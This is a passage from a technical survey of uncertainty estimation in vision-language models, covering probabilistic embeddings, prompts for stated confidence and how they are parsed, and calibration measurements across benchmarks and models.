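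For captions, ProLIP's variances mostly match the intuition that more general text should be more uncertain. Among the three million web captions of the Conceptual Captions dataset, "film series" had the highest variance, and a long caption about a rap artist's near-death story had the lowest. Chun and colleagues also used HierarCaps, which gives each image four captions in a human-verified order from general ("water sports") to specific (a kite surfer in the air on a red board). The more general caption had the larger variance in 90.0% of comparisons between neighbouring levels.

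More specific captions also tend to be longer, so ranking them by word count would give much the same order. ProLIP did worst on the step between the two most general levels (78.2%), where a caption such as "water sports" becomes "kite surfing" without getting longer. But ProLIP also gives high variances to some long captions that contain almost no information, so length is not the whole explanation.

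Images of single objects on a white background have high variances, while complex scenes have low ones. Chun and colleagues compared full images with versions that showed only some of their segments. As measured by H, the full image's distribution lay inside that of the reduced version in more than 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Average uncertainty hardly differed, at 0.014 for full images and 0.015 for the most reduced versions.

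Some of these patterns come from the inclusion losses, which train the model to give captions wider distributions than images, and masked inputs wider distributions than full ones. The test with reduced images measures something close to the second rule, so it shows that a rule imposed in training carries over to a different way of removing content.

The inclusion loss for masked captions also partly imposes the result for short captions, because masked captions have fewer readable words. The matching loss probably contributes too, since it widens the embeddings of general captions, as the four-image example showed. The high variance of long but uninformative captions is better evidence of learning, because neither inclusion loss requires it.

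### How captions shape image uncertainty

Whether ProLIP assigns higher uncertainty to plain or crowded images depends on how people wrote the training captions. Chun and colleagues compare two kinds of dataset. In the first, every caption lists exactly what the image shows. A photograph of a lone clock shares its caption, "a clock", with many other photographs, while the list for a crowded kitchen fits almost no other image, so the simpler image is more uncertain. In the second, each caption picks out one thing. The same kitchen photograph could be captioned "a kettle", "a window" or "a cat on a chair", so the crowded image is more uncertain.

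Chun and colleagues say that web data mix the two styles but contain more captions that describe the whole scene. They expect no strong general link between an image's uncertainty and its complexity. The link is more direct for captions, because the number of images a caption could describe depends mainly on the caption itself.

An image's variance can thus be a misleading warning of errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, uncertainty had a correlation of −0.98 with ProLIP's accuracy, so the model misclassified uncertain images more often, but on ImageNet the correlation was +0.98, so it misclassified them less often. Chun and colleagues explain that a product photograph on a white background fits many captions but is easy to classify, while a busy scene fits fewer captions and is harder. Sending ImageNet's high-variance images to a person for review would therefore select the easier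 ones.

Image variance also rises only slightly when images are deliberately damaged. Covering 10% of each image raised average uncertainty from 0.0148 to 0.0153 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.6% to 73.2%. In another test, a single step of an attack that adds noise designed to mislead the model cut accuracy from 72.9% to 20.0% but raised average uncertainty only from 0.0147 to 0.0149.

### Predicting failed searches

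The usual test for retrieval is whether uncertainty predicts failed searches. Evaluators sort the queries from least to most uncertain and divide them into ten equal bins. For each bin they compute Recall@1, the share of queries whose top result counts as correct. Recall@1 should fall as uncertainty rises, and if it falls at every step, the rank correlation ρ between bin number and Recall@1 is −1.

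Nautiyal and colleagues ran this test on GeoFlowVLM and three other post-hoc methods, all trained on the same million web pairs. They used four datasets, with CLIP and SigLIP as the frozen models, and searched in both directions, which makes 16 settings. Two of the datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, contain captioned photographs, and only the original image-caption pairs count as correct. The other two contain photographs of birds and flowers, and any result from the right class counts. The table averages the correlations over the eight settings for each kind of dataset.

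| Method | Mean ρ, COCO and Flickr30k | Mean ρ, birds and flowers | Settings with ρ above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbVLM | −0.87 | −0.48 | 2 |
| AsymVLM, power spherical | −0.90 | −0.49 | 1 |
| AsymVLM, von Mises–Fisher | −0.93 | −0.52 | 1 |
| GroVE | −0.22 | −0.21 | 2 |
| GeoFlowVLM | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |

GeoFlowVLM was the only method with a negative correlation in all 16 settings. Its advantage comes entirely from the images of birds and flowers. On captioned photographs, both versions of AsymVLM had better average correlations and took far less compute to run.

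Nautiyal and colleagues suggest that AsymVLM and ProbVLM perform poorly on birds and flowers because a distribution with one peak cannot cover several classes. This can only be part of the reason, because the power spherical version of AsymVLM has one-peaked distributions whether it uses CLIP or SigLIP, yet its correlation for text queries about flowers was +0.66 using CLIP and −0.98 using SigLIP.

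For text queries, Nautiyal and colleagues ranked captions by the inverse of ProbVLM's variance, which meant counting captions with wide distributions as certain. They did this because it gave the same order of bins as the other methods. If they had used the variance as intended, ProbVLM's strong correlations for text queries would have had the wrong sign.

The comparison also uses different training data for ProbVLM and GroVE than their developers did. According to Chun and colleagues, ProbVLM's developers trained it on small caption datasets such as COCO. Here it was trained on web captions and tested on datasets it had not seen. GroVE's own evaluation included the flower classes, so an unfamiliar benchmark cannot explain its weak results on them, but the change of training data might. The comparison is also not independent, because Ju co-wrote both AsymVLM and GeoFlowVLM.

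An uncertainty score can have a correlation close to −1 and still be only modestly good at picking out failures. For COCO captions with CLIP, GeoFlowVLM's correlation was −0.98. Recall@1 was 59.8% for the most certain tenth of captions, 51.2% for a tenth in the middle and 30.0% for the least certain tenth. If recall changes smoothly between these points, the AUROC is only about 0.6. A user who kept only the most certain tenth would still get the wrong image, by COCO's labels, for about two captions in five.

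Because those labels are so incomplete, a search for a general caption can return a photograph that matches it and still count as a failure. Falling recall on COCO is therefore good evidence that a score detects captions with many matches, but weaker evidence that it predicts bad results.

### Predicting wrong labels

For zero-shot classification, evaluators reject the most uncertain images and check whether accuracy on the rest rises. Ju and colleagues tested REPVLM this way against six alternatives on six datasets. They ran the test with each of three sources of web pairs for learning the densities, which gives 18 combinations of dataset and source.

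After rejecting 90% of ImageNet images, REPVLM was about 73% accurate on the rest. Running CLIP repeatedly with dropout gave 71%, and ProbVLM gave 66–67%. REPVLM had the highest accuracy in 10 of the 18 combinations, but much simpler scores sometimes did better. On photographs of food, the length of CLIP's embedding before rescaling gave 93.4%, while REPVLM reached at most 90.4%. On sketches, the cosine between an embedding and the average embedding beat REPVLM with two of the three data sources.

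Ju and colleagues also report the rank correlation between the share of rejected images and accuracy. This correlation is 1 if accuracy rises at every step, and it separates the methods poorly. On sketches, with densities learned from Conceptual Captions, six of the seven methods scored 1, but their accuracy after 90% rejection ranged from 60.6% to 67.2%.

GeoFlowVLM was more accurate than REPVLM in all ten settings that Nautiyal and colleagues tried, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points after 90% rejection. ProbVLM, which did badly in the REPVLM paper, had the highest accuracy in three of them. In one of the three, ImageNet with SigLIP, ProbVLM reached 83.5%, GeoFlowVLM 81.0% and REPVLM 79.7%. REPVLM's rank correlation was negative there, so rejecting the images it rated as uncertain tended to lower accuracy. The ranking of methods depends on the frozen model.

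GeoFlowVLM improves on REPVLM, but the term it adds partly reflects how common the class name is. The term measures how rarely web captions pair images like the input with the predicted class. Across 928 ImageNet classes, it had a rank correlation of −0.59 with the number of training captions that mention the class. An ordinary photograph of a rare dog breed can therefore get a high uncertainty score because few captions name the breed, even if CLIP recognises it well.

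Neither comparison includes BayesVLM. Ju and colleagues excluded it because they class it as purely aleatoric, and Nautiyal and colleagues excluded it because it needs access to the encoder's last layers.

The main results of both papers also omit the simplest baseline, the highest softmax probability. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing methods struggle to beat it. A possible reason is that the REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM scores depend on the image and the predicted class, but not on the other classes on the list. Adding "puppy" to a list that contains "dog" makes an error more likely and lowers the softmax probability of "dog", but the two scores do not change as long as "dog" remains the top prediction. The score from the class-wise Gaussians of Lin and colleagues does change, because it includes CLIP's softmax probability.

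ViLU takes the other classes into account without using distributions. It is a small network trained to predict whether CLIP's label is wrong. Its inputs are the image embedding, the text embedding of the predicted class, and a mixture of all the candidate classes' text embeddings, with weights that depend on the image. In one example from the paper, CLIP labels an Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with high softmax probability. The mixture can show that a similar breed is among the candidates.

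ViLU learns to separate right predictions from wrong ones by training on predictions with known outcomes. Errors get more weight in training when they are rare. At 90% accuracy, an error has 2.3 times the weight of a correct prediction. Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU on 16 datasets and report consistent improvements over the softmax baseline and BayesVLM. They note that BayesVLM's training objective does not target errors.

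ViLU has one advantage in this comparison, because it learns from examples of CLIP's mistakes, while REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM need only image-text pairs. But ViLU's training assumes that the right answer is among the candidates, so it includes no cases like a photograph of a fox where the only options are "dog" and "cat". GeoFlowVLM is more likely to detect that error, because web captions rarely describe a fox as a dog.

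## How a model is asked to state its confidence

Developers can get a stated confidence from any multimodal language model just by adding a sentence to the prompt, whereas a probabilistic embedding requires a special encoder or an adapter. The number they get depends on the wording of that sentence and on how their software reads the reply.

Researchers first developed the formats for text-only models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a language model to express its uncertainty in words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), in which a model judges an answer it has already given. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for an answer with a probability, and also for several guesses with a probability each. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared such prompts and found that the stated confidence was too high.

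Early comparisons of stated confidence with other signals disagree, according to the summary in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Tian and colleagues found stated probabilities better calibrated than the model's conditional probabilities, which they estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among several sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but the formats remain in use.

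### One question in six formats

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Tyne Bridge in Newcastle and asks when the bridge opened. The correct answer is 1928, but the model mistakes the bridge for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, a larger steel arch of similar design, and answers 1932. The table shows what each format might produce. The outputs are invented, but most of the instructions paraphrase published prompts.

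| Format | Instruction | Example output | Model calls | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Answer, then rate your confidence from 0 to 100% | 1932, 90% | 1 | No |
| Verbal scale | Answer, then pick a confidence level from this list | 1932, "likely" | 1, or 2 if the rating comes later | No |
| Several candidates | Give three guesses and the probability of each | 1932, 95%; 1928, 80%; 1931, 50% | 1 | No |
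| P(True) | Is the possible answer "1932" (A) true or (B) false? | 75% for "true" | 2 | Yes |
| Permission to abstain | Reply "unknown" if you cannot answer confidently | unknown | 1 | No |
| Separate scores | Rate what you see and how you reason, each from 0 to 10 | 1932, seeing 4, reasoning 9 | 1 | No |

When a model gives its confidence as a number alongside its answer, software has to find that number in the reply. Seifi and colleagues asked for replies in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the answer and one for the confidence. Across their twelve models, 9.6% of replies did not fit the format, with rates for individual models ranging from 2.7% to 25.9%. They assigned these replies the highest possible uncertainty, so their uncertainty scores partly reflect formatting errors.

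A more lenient parser makes other mistakes. The one in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) accepts "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100", and takes the first well-formed value. If a reply mentions that mist hides 40% of the bridge before it states 90% confidence, such a parser could return 40%. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, avoid this by asking the model to put the number between tags after its reasoning. However, their prompts include a sample reply with 80% confidence, which a model might copy.

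A verbal scale is easier to parse, but someone has to decide what probability each word stands for. If one developer converts "likely" to 70% and another converts it to 85%, the same replies get different calibration errors. Ranking replies by confidence is safer because it depends only on the order of the levels.

Confidence is hard to read from token probabilities when two levels on a verbal scale begin with the same word. The probability of "almost", for example, does not show whether the model is about to write "almost certain" or "almost impossible". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) modifies an earlier text-only prompt so that every level begins with a different token.

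**Asking for several candidates**, also called top-K prompting, makes the model consider answers other than its first. The software keeps the candidate with the highest probability. The probabilities in the table add up to 225%, but they should total at most 100% because the bridge opened in only one year. They come from the sample reply that Xuan and colleagues show the model for a problem about the maximum flow through a network. The probabilities in the sample reply for a true-or-false question also total more than 100%, with 80% for one option and 60% for the other.

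A developer could divide each value by the total, which would reduce 95% to 42%. That assumes the values are shares of a total, but the model may have rated each guess separately. The format also costs more because the model writes more text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared costs on text classification. Two guesses with probabilities cost 2.3 times as much as a label alone, while one label with a number cost 1.7 times as much.

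**P(True).** In the second call, the model sees the question and its own answer, and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The software ignores the text of this choice and reads the probabilities:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The model may write the same option in several ways, so Seifi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all of them. Suppose the next token is "A" with probability 45%, "(A" with 15% and "True" with 6%. Forms of the other option get 22%, and unrelated tokens get 12%. Then P(True) is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines P(True) as the probability of the token "True" alone. That definition would give 0.06 in this example, so it needs a prompt that makes the model reply with exactly that word.

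Generation settings can also distort P(True). A common setting called top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and discards the rest. If "A" alone has 92%, it is the only token kept, and P(True) becomes exactly 1. Seifi and colleagues therefore use the raw scores from before this filtering. Merdjanovska and colleagues point out that several commercial services do not return token probabilities. A developer who uses such a service can still ask for a number in the second call, a method researchers call self-reflection.

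A prompt can allow the model to abstain. Seifi and colleagues count any reply that contains "unknown" as an abstention, so "The architect is unknown, but the bridge opened in 1932" counts as an abstention and "I can't tell from this photo" counts as an answer. This format also has no adjustable threshold, and a user who gets "unknown" doesn't learn the model's best guess.

How often models abstain depends heavily on the kind of answer they are prompted to give. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions about images, the twelve models abstained on 16.8% of questions when prompted for only the final answer, and on 3.3% when prompted for a detailed one. Accuracy was about 55% in both cases, so the drop in abstention was not because the questions had become easier. On MMMU, a multiple-choice test, models got more than half of the questions wrong but abstained on only 6.2%. Seifi and colleagues suggest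 that a list of options pushes a model to choose one.

**Separate scores.** The example answer is wrong because the model misidentified the bridge, not because it misremembered a date. A single number hides this difference, while two scores can show whether the user should take a better photograph or check the fact elsewhere. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, describe the format as used by VL-Calibration, a model trained to produce it. The model writes a description of the image, its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 10 for each. The software divides the scores by 10 and combines them with the harmonic mean:

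c = 2 · c(seeing) · c(reasoning) / (c(seeing) + c(reasoning))

The harmonic mean of 0.4 and 0.9 is 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary average, so the lower score counts for more. The harmonic mean is not the probability that both steps are right, which would be 0.36 if 0.4 were the chance of identifying the bridge correctly and 0.9 the chance of then giving the right year. The software needs a rule for two scores of zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

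### The digits and the probabilities behind them

A model writes "90%" token by token, like any other text. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a softmax to the model's raw scores for the tokens on the confidence scale, which gives the probability of writing each value. The written number is a single value from this distribution, usually the most likely one. Reading only that number discards the other values the model might have written. The expected value takes them into account. For a scale from 0 to 10, Yang and colleagues calculate it as

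μ = Σ (c/10) · P(C = c)

where C is the score and the sum runs over all values c from 0 to 10. Suppose the model gives the token "9" a probability of 40%, "8" 25%, "5" 20% and "2" 15%. It writes "9", so the stated confidence is 90%, but the expected value is 69%. For another question, it gives "9" a probability of 90% and "10" the remaining 10%. It again writes "9", but the expected value is 91%. The written digits are identical, and only the expected value separates the two answers.

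Many models write percentages one digit at a time. For these, Merdjanovska and colleagues add the expected values of the two digits:

expected confidence = 10 · Σ d · P(tens = d) + Σ d · P(units = d)

Suppose the model writes "95". For the tens digit, it assigned a probability of 60% to "9", 30% to "8" and 10% to "5", so the expected digit is 8.3, which contributes 83 points. For the units digit, it assigned 80% to "5" and 10% each to "8" and "0", which adds 4.8 points. The expected confidence is therefore 87.8%.

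This is an approximation, because the probabilities for the second digit apply only after a "9" and might be different after an "8". Measuring the difference would take an extra run for each possible first digit, and most services return probabilities only for the text that the model wrote. The expected value in the example is off by at most 3.6 points, because the second digit can change the result by at most 9 points and the unknown cases have a combined probability of 40%.

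A value of 100 causes a larger problem, because the formula handles only two digits. It counts the "1" at the start of "100" as ten points, so a 20% probability of writing "100" adds about 2 points instead of 20. A scale from 0 to 10 has a similar problem if the model writes "10" as two tokens, because the first token is then the same as for a score of 1. In both cases, the software also has to check the next token.

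Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the expected value with Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, on four classification datasets. The written numbers took at most 12 different values on any dataset, while the expected values took between 630 and 2,227, which gives the user more thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, which asks whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, a user might want at least 98% accuracy on the labels they keep. With the written numbers, one threshold rejected 23.6% of labels and gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next met the target but rejected 39.7%. With the expected value, rejecting 28.1% was enough to meet the target.

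The expected value separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the written number (AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670), and ECE was almost the same (0.234 against 0.235). The main benefit is therefore a finer scale, which is available only where the provider returns token probabilities.

### Why the answers cluster

On SST-2, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found the same pattern in six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions without images. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of its replies.

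Models trained to reason at length before answering also tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question from three such models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also clustered at high confidence.

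The results are similar for questions about images. In Seifi and colleagues' experiments, 80.7% of the replies that the software could read gave the maximum confidence, but average accuracy was only 61%. Using larger models did not fix this overconfidence.

One explanation is that models are more likely to produce certain numbers as text, whatever the question. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the scale. Models still tended to give round numbers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Both results suggest that this tendency partly determines the stated confidence. Even so, all six models usually gave higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88.

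Dai and Wang also varied the number of steps on the scale. They measured the quality of the confidence with meta-d′, a statistic from psychology. It compares the share of correct answers whose confidence exceeds a cut-off with the share of wrong answers that do, after converting both shares to positions on a bell curve. Meta-d′ is zero if the two shares are equal, and about 1.05 if 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones exceed the cut-off.

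In Dai and Wang's tests, a confidence scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results on average. Compared with a scale from 0 to 100, it raised meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. Part of the difference may come from the cut-offs, which Dai and Wang set at 90% and 95% of the scale. A score of 19 out of 20 exceeds the first cut-off, but 9 out of 10 does not, so the score a model gives most often can fall on either side depending on the scale. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is small, and Dai and Wang did not test it on questions about images.

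Clustering also affects comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers against the share that the user rejects. If half the answers have a confidence of 95%, a threshold can only keep or reject them together. Many published evaluations nevertheless draw straight lines between the available points, as if the user could stop anywhere in between. For Qwen3-32B's written numbers, this raised the area under the curve from 0.713 to 0.758. The written numbers then appeared better than the token probability of the label (0.723), although they were worse when the curve was drawn in steps, which reflect the choices a user has.

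### Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting

Xuan and colleagues designed Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting (VCAP) for questions about images. Like the two-score format, it separates seeing from reasoning, but it needs only prompts, not training. In the first call, the model describes the image in detail and states its confidence in the description. In the second, it gets the image again with its description and score, and is instructed to take the score into account, solve the task, and state its confidence in the answer.

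For the photograph of the bridge, the first reply might describe a steel arch bridge with stone towers, probably in Sydney, with 60% confidence. The second might give the answer "1932" with 65% confidence. VCAP has no formula for combining the two scores, so how much the first affects the second depends on the model. The method needs two calls to the model but no token probabilities, and the software only has to read the final number.

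Xuan and colleagues compared VCAP with three other prompts on IsoBench, a set of problems that includes function plots, chess positions, science diagrams and drawings of networks. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The plain prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence in one call. Top-K asks for three guesses. Self-reflection asks for the answer in one call and the confidence in a second.

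| Prompt | Calls | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 7B model | Accuracy, 72B model | ECE, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Top-K | 1 | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 2 | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| VCAP | 2 | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

VCAP had the lowest ECE for both models and the highest accuracy for the larger one. Its ECE was lower than top-K's by 0.038 for the small model and 0.082 for the large one. It was lower than that of self-reflection, which also takes two calls, by 0.012 and 0.037. The advantage also varied with the task. The large model's ECE on mathematics problems was 0.261 with VCAP and 0.348 with self-reflection, but on chess it was 0.664 with VCAP and 0.612 with self-reflection.

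Higher accuracy may explain VCAP's whole advantage over self-reflection. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Xuan and colleagues found most models overconfident across a wide range of levels. On this assumption, the large model's average confidence was 96.8% with the plain prompt, 92.5% with self-reflection and 93.5% with VCAP. The small model's figures were 94.4%, 91.3% and 91.6%. VCAP would then have made the models slightly more confident than self-reflection did, and its ECE would be lower only because more answers were correct.

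The comparison also lacks a prompt that asks for a description without a score, so the gain may come from describing the image first rather than from rating the description. For the science questions, the first prompt includes the question and its answer options, so the description is not purely visual. Xuan and colleagues report accuracy and ECE for VCAP but not AUROC, which would show whether the prompt helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

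## How closely stated confidence matches accuracy

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) report an early measurement on images in *Overconfidence is Key*. In December 2023, they asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision deliberately hard questions about 39 photographs from Japan, such as how many birds are in a flock. The models had to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
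|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 0.113 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 0.384 |

For the flock, GPT-4V gave no count and 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered "100" with 80% confidence. But GPT-4V gave a count of one octopus, with 100% confidence, when there were five. With so few photographs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. GPT-4V's overconfidence of 11 points could therefore be due to chance, but Gemini Pro Vision's 38 points could not.

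Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also report net calibration error, a signed version of ECE that, unlike ECE, shows whether confidence is too high or too low. It averages accuracy minus confidence over the bins, so overconfident bins count as negative and underconfident ones as positive. It was −0.113 for GPT-4V and −0.384 for Gemini Pro Vision. These values are the same size as ECE, so neither model was underconfident in any bin. Mean confidence is therefore accuracy plus ECE, as in the VCAP comparison (50.0 + 38.4 = 88.4% for Gemini Pro Vision).

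ECE is hard to compare between models of different ability. On a set of text-based mathematics problems, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro found a mean confidence of 99.8% for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 solved 93% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.072, while GPT-3.5 solved 25% and had an ECE of 0.748. The tenfold difference in ECE comes from accuracy, because the two models had the same mean confidence.

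### Ten models on five benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues published a much larger comparison in May 2025. They tested ten models on five benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects, here with ten answer options), VideoMMMU (educational videos, each shown as 32 frames), Visual SimpleQA (facts about what an image shows), and MathVista and MathVision (mathematics with diagrams). They gave each model the plain prompt from the VCAP comparison and calculated ECE with ten bins.

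They divide the models into three groups. The first, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can reason with images, for instance by examining an image again midway. The second reasons at length, but only in text. The third consists of instruction-tuned models, which developers train mainly to follow instructions. The table gives the results for two benchmarks, along with an implied mean confidence, which is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

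| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | MathVision accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning with images** | | | | | | |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 78% | 56.0% | 0.111 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 86% | 52.4% | 0.327 | 85% |
| **Reasoning in text** | | | | | | |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 95% | 51.0% | 0.447 | 96% |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 55.2% | 0.312 | 86% | 39.6% | 0.427 | 82% |
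| Kimi-VL Thinking | 45.2% | 0.433 | 89% | 30.5% | 0.598 | 90% |
| **Instruction-tuned** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97% | 43.0% | 0.535 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 93% | 40.8% | 0.580 | 99% |
| InternVL3 78B | 55.1% | 0.387 | 94% | 34.2% | 0.617 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 88% | 24.9% | 0.660 | 91% |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | 38.7% | 0.492 | 88% | 28.3% | 0.612 | 90% |

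The implied confidence equals a model's true mean confidence only if the model is not underconfident in any bin. Otherwise it is an upper limit, because overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others partly cancel in the mean. For o3 on MMMU-Pro, the true mean confidence is between 69% and 78%.

o3 also had the lowest ECE on two of the other three benchmarks. On Visual SimpleQA, o4-mini did slightly better (0.069 against 0.085). On MathVista, even o3 had an ECE of 0.242. All ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0% there, a surprisingly narrow range given that their MathVision scores span 31 points. One possible cause is that the scoring marked some correct answers wrong, which would make every model look more overconfident than it was.

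### How much of the difference is accuracy

GPT-4.1 has a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MathVision (0.535 against 0.660) only because it is more accurate. It got 43% of the problems right, against 25% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but its implied confidence was also higher, at about 97% against 91%. Across the eight models that do not reason with images, implied confidence on MMMU-Pro varies by 11 points and accuracy by 32, so most of the variation in their ECE reflects accuracy rather than how well their confidence predicts whether an answer is right.

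The same arithmetic weakens one of Xuan and colleagues' conclusions. They compare GPT-4.1 with o1, and Kimi-VL Instruct with Kimi-VL Thinking, and conclude that reasoning in text slightly improves calibration. But the improvement comes almost entirely from higher accuracy, since the reasoning models are hardly less confident. On MathVision, o1's ECE is 0.088 lower than GPT-4.1's, and its accuracy, which is 8 points higher, accounts for 0.080 of that difference. For the two Kimi models, the gain in accuracy accounts for the whole difference on both benchmarks in the table.

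o3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro is only 3.3 points above o1's, but its ECE is 0.198 lower. Most of that reduction must come from lower stated confidence.

Lower confidence alone would not show self-knowledge, because a model that always states the same confidence can also have a low expected calibration error (ECE). VideoMMMU provides a partial test of self-knowledge because it has three types of questions. Perception questions require finding information in the video, comprehension questions require understanding the concepts it explains, and adaptation questions require applying those concepts to a new problem.

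| Question type | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 implied confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 74.9% | 97% | 74.6% | 82% |
| Comprehension | 62.3% | 97% | 71.2% | 76% |
| Adaptation | 40.8% | 96% | 41.7% | 51% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 34 points from the first question type to the last, while its implied confidence fell by less than 2. With o3, confidence fell along with accuracy. Even if some of o3's bins were underconfident, its mean confidence must have dropped by at least 16 points, so it gave lower confidence to harder types of question. These figures do not include AUROC, which would measure how well o3's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones within a single type.

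Two similar ECEs can also come from different levels of accuracy and confidence. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.477 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MMMU-Pro, close to Xuan and colleagues' 0.496. But their precision-recall figures imply an accuracy of only about 24%, compared with 38.7% in the earlier study, probably because they asked for an option label without any reasoning. The implied confidence is then at most 71%, compared with 88% in the earlier study.

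Dang and colleagues entered 50% when a reply contained no readable confidence, which may explain some of the lower confidence. The effect could be large on MMBench, an easier benchmark, where the same model was right about 88% of the time but had an ECE of 0.376. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.12 to the ECE. The remaining 0.25 or more must come from confidences that were too low, most likely because of the 50% default.

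### The same question as an image or as text

Xuan and colleagues ran two further tests of whether images themselves make confidence less reliable. The first used a version of MMMU-Pro in which the whole question, including its text, appears inside the image. Both accuracy and calibration got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini. The instruction-tuned models all had an ECE above 0.4, including GPT-4.1, which had scored 0.321 when it received the question as text. Because accuracy fell too, ECE would have risen somewhat even if the models had stated the same confidence as before.

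The second test used IsoBench, the problem set from the VCAP comparison, which provides the same content as images and as text. A function can appear as a plot or a formula, and a chess position as a picture of the board or a list of moves.

| Model | Overall ECE, image | Overall ECE, text | Mathematics, image | Mathematics, text | Games, image | Games, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.520 | 0.460 |
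| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.008 | 0.724 | 0.534 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.522 | 0.425 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.283 | 0.309 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.162 | 0.106 |

Nine of the ten models had a higher overall ECE with images than with text. In mathematics, this is probably because they stated about the same confidence for both. Qwen2.5-VL 72B solved 60.3% of the problems from images, with an implied confidence of 96%. In text form, its ECE was 0.008, so its accuracy and mean confidence were less than one percentage point apart. Xuan and colleagues note that the models find these problems fairly easy as text. A confidence of 96% would suit the text version, and the model apparently did not lower it when it had to read a plot.

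Some models do not lower their confidence on subjects where they are much less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 78.0% of the science questions right from images and 28.4% of the games questions, but its implied confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was 94% for science and 98% for games. These estimates are approximate. For the 72B model on science, the sum is 100.6%, which is impossible for a mean confidence, so that model must have been underconfident in at least one bin.

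The exception is o3, whose overall ECE was lower with images than with text. This may be because errors in different subjects cancel when the subjects are combined. Suppose a bin contains answers at 80% confidence, and the model is right 70% of the time on chess and 90% of the time on science. Each subject alone shows a gap of 10 points, but with equal numbers of questions the combined bin shows none. With images, o3's overall ECE of 0.037 is well below its figures for mathematics (0.088), games (0.162) and science (0.094), which suggests that such cancellation occurred. A simple average over the four subjects, including algorithms, gives about 0.095 for both images and text, so on that measure o3 was equally well calibrated with both, which is still a better result than for most of the other models.

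### Does reasoning with images improve calibration?

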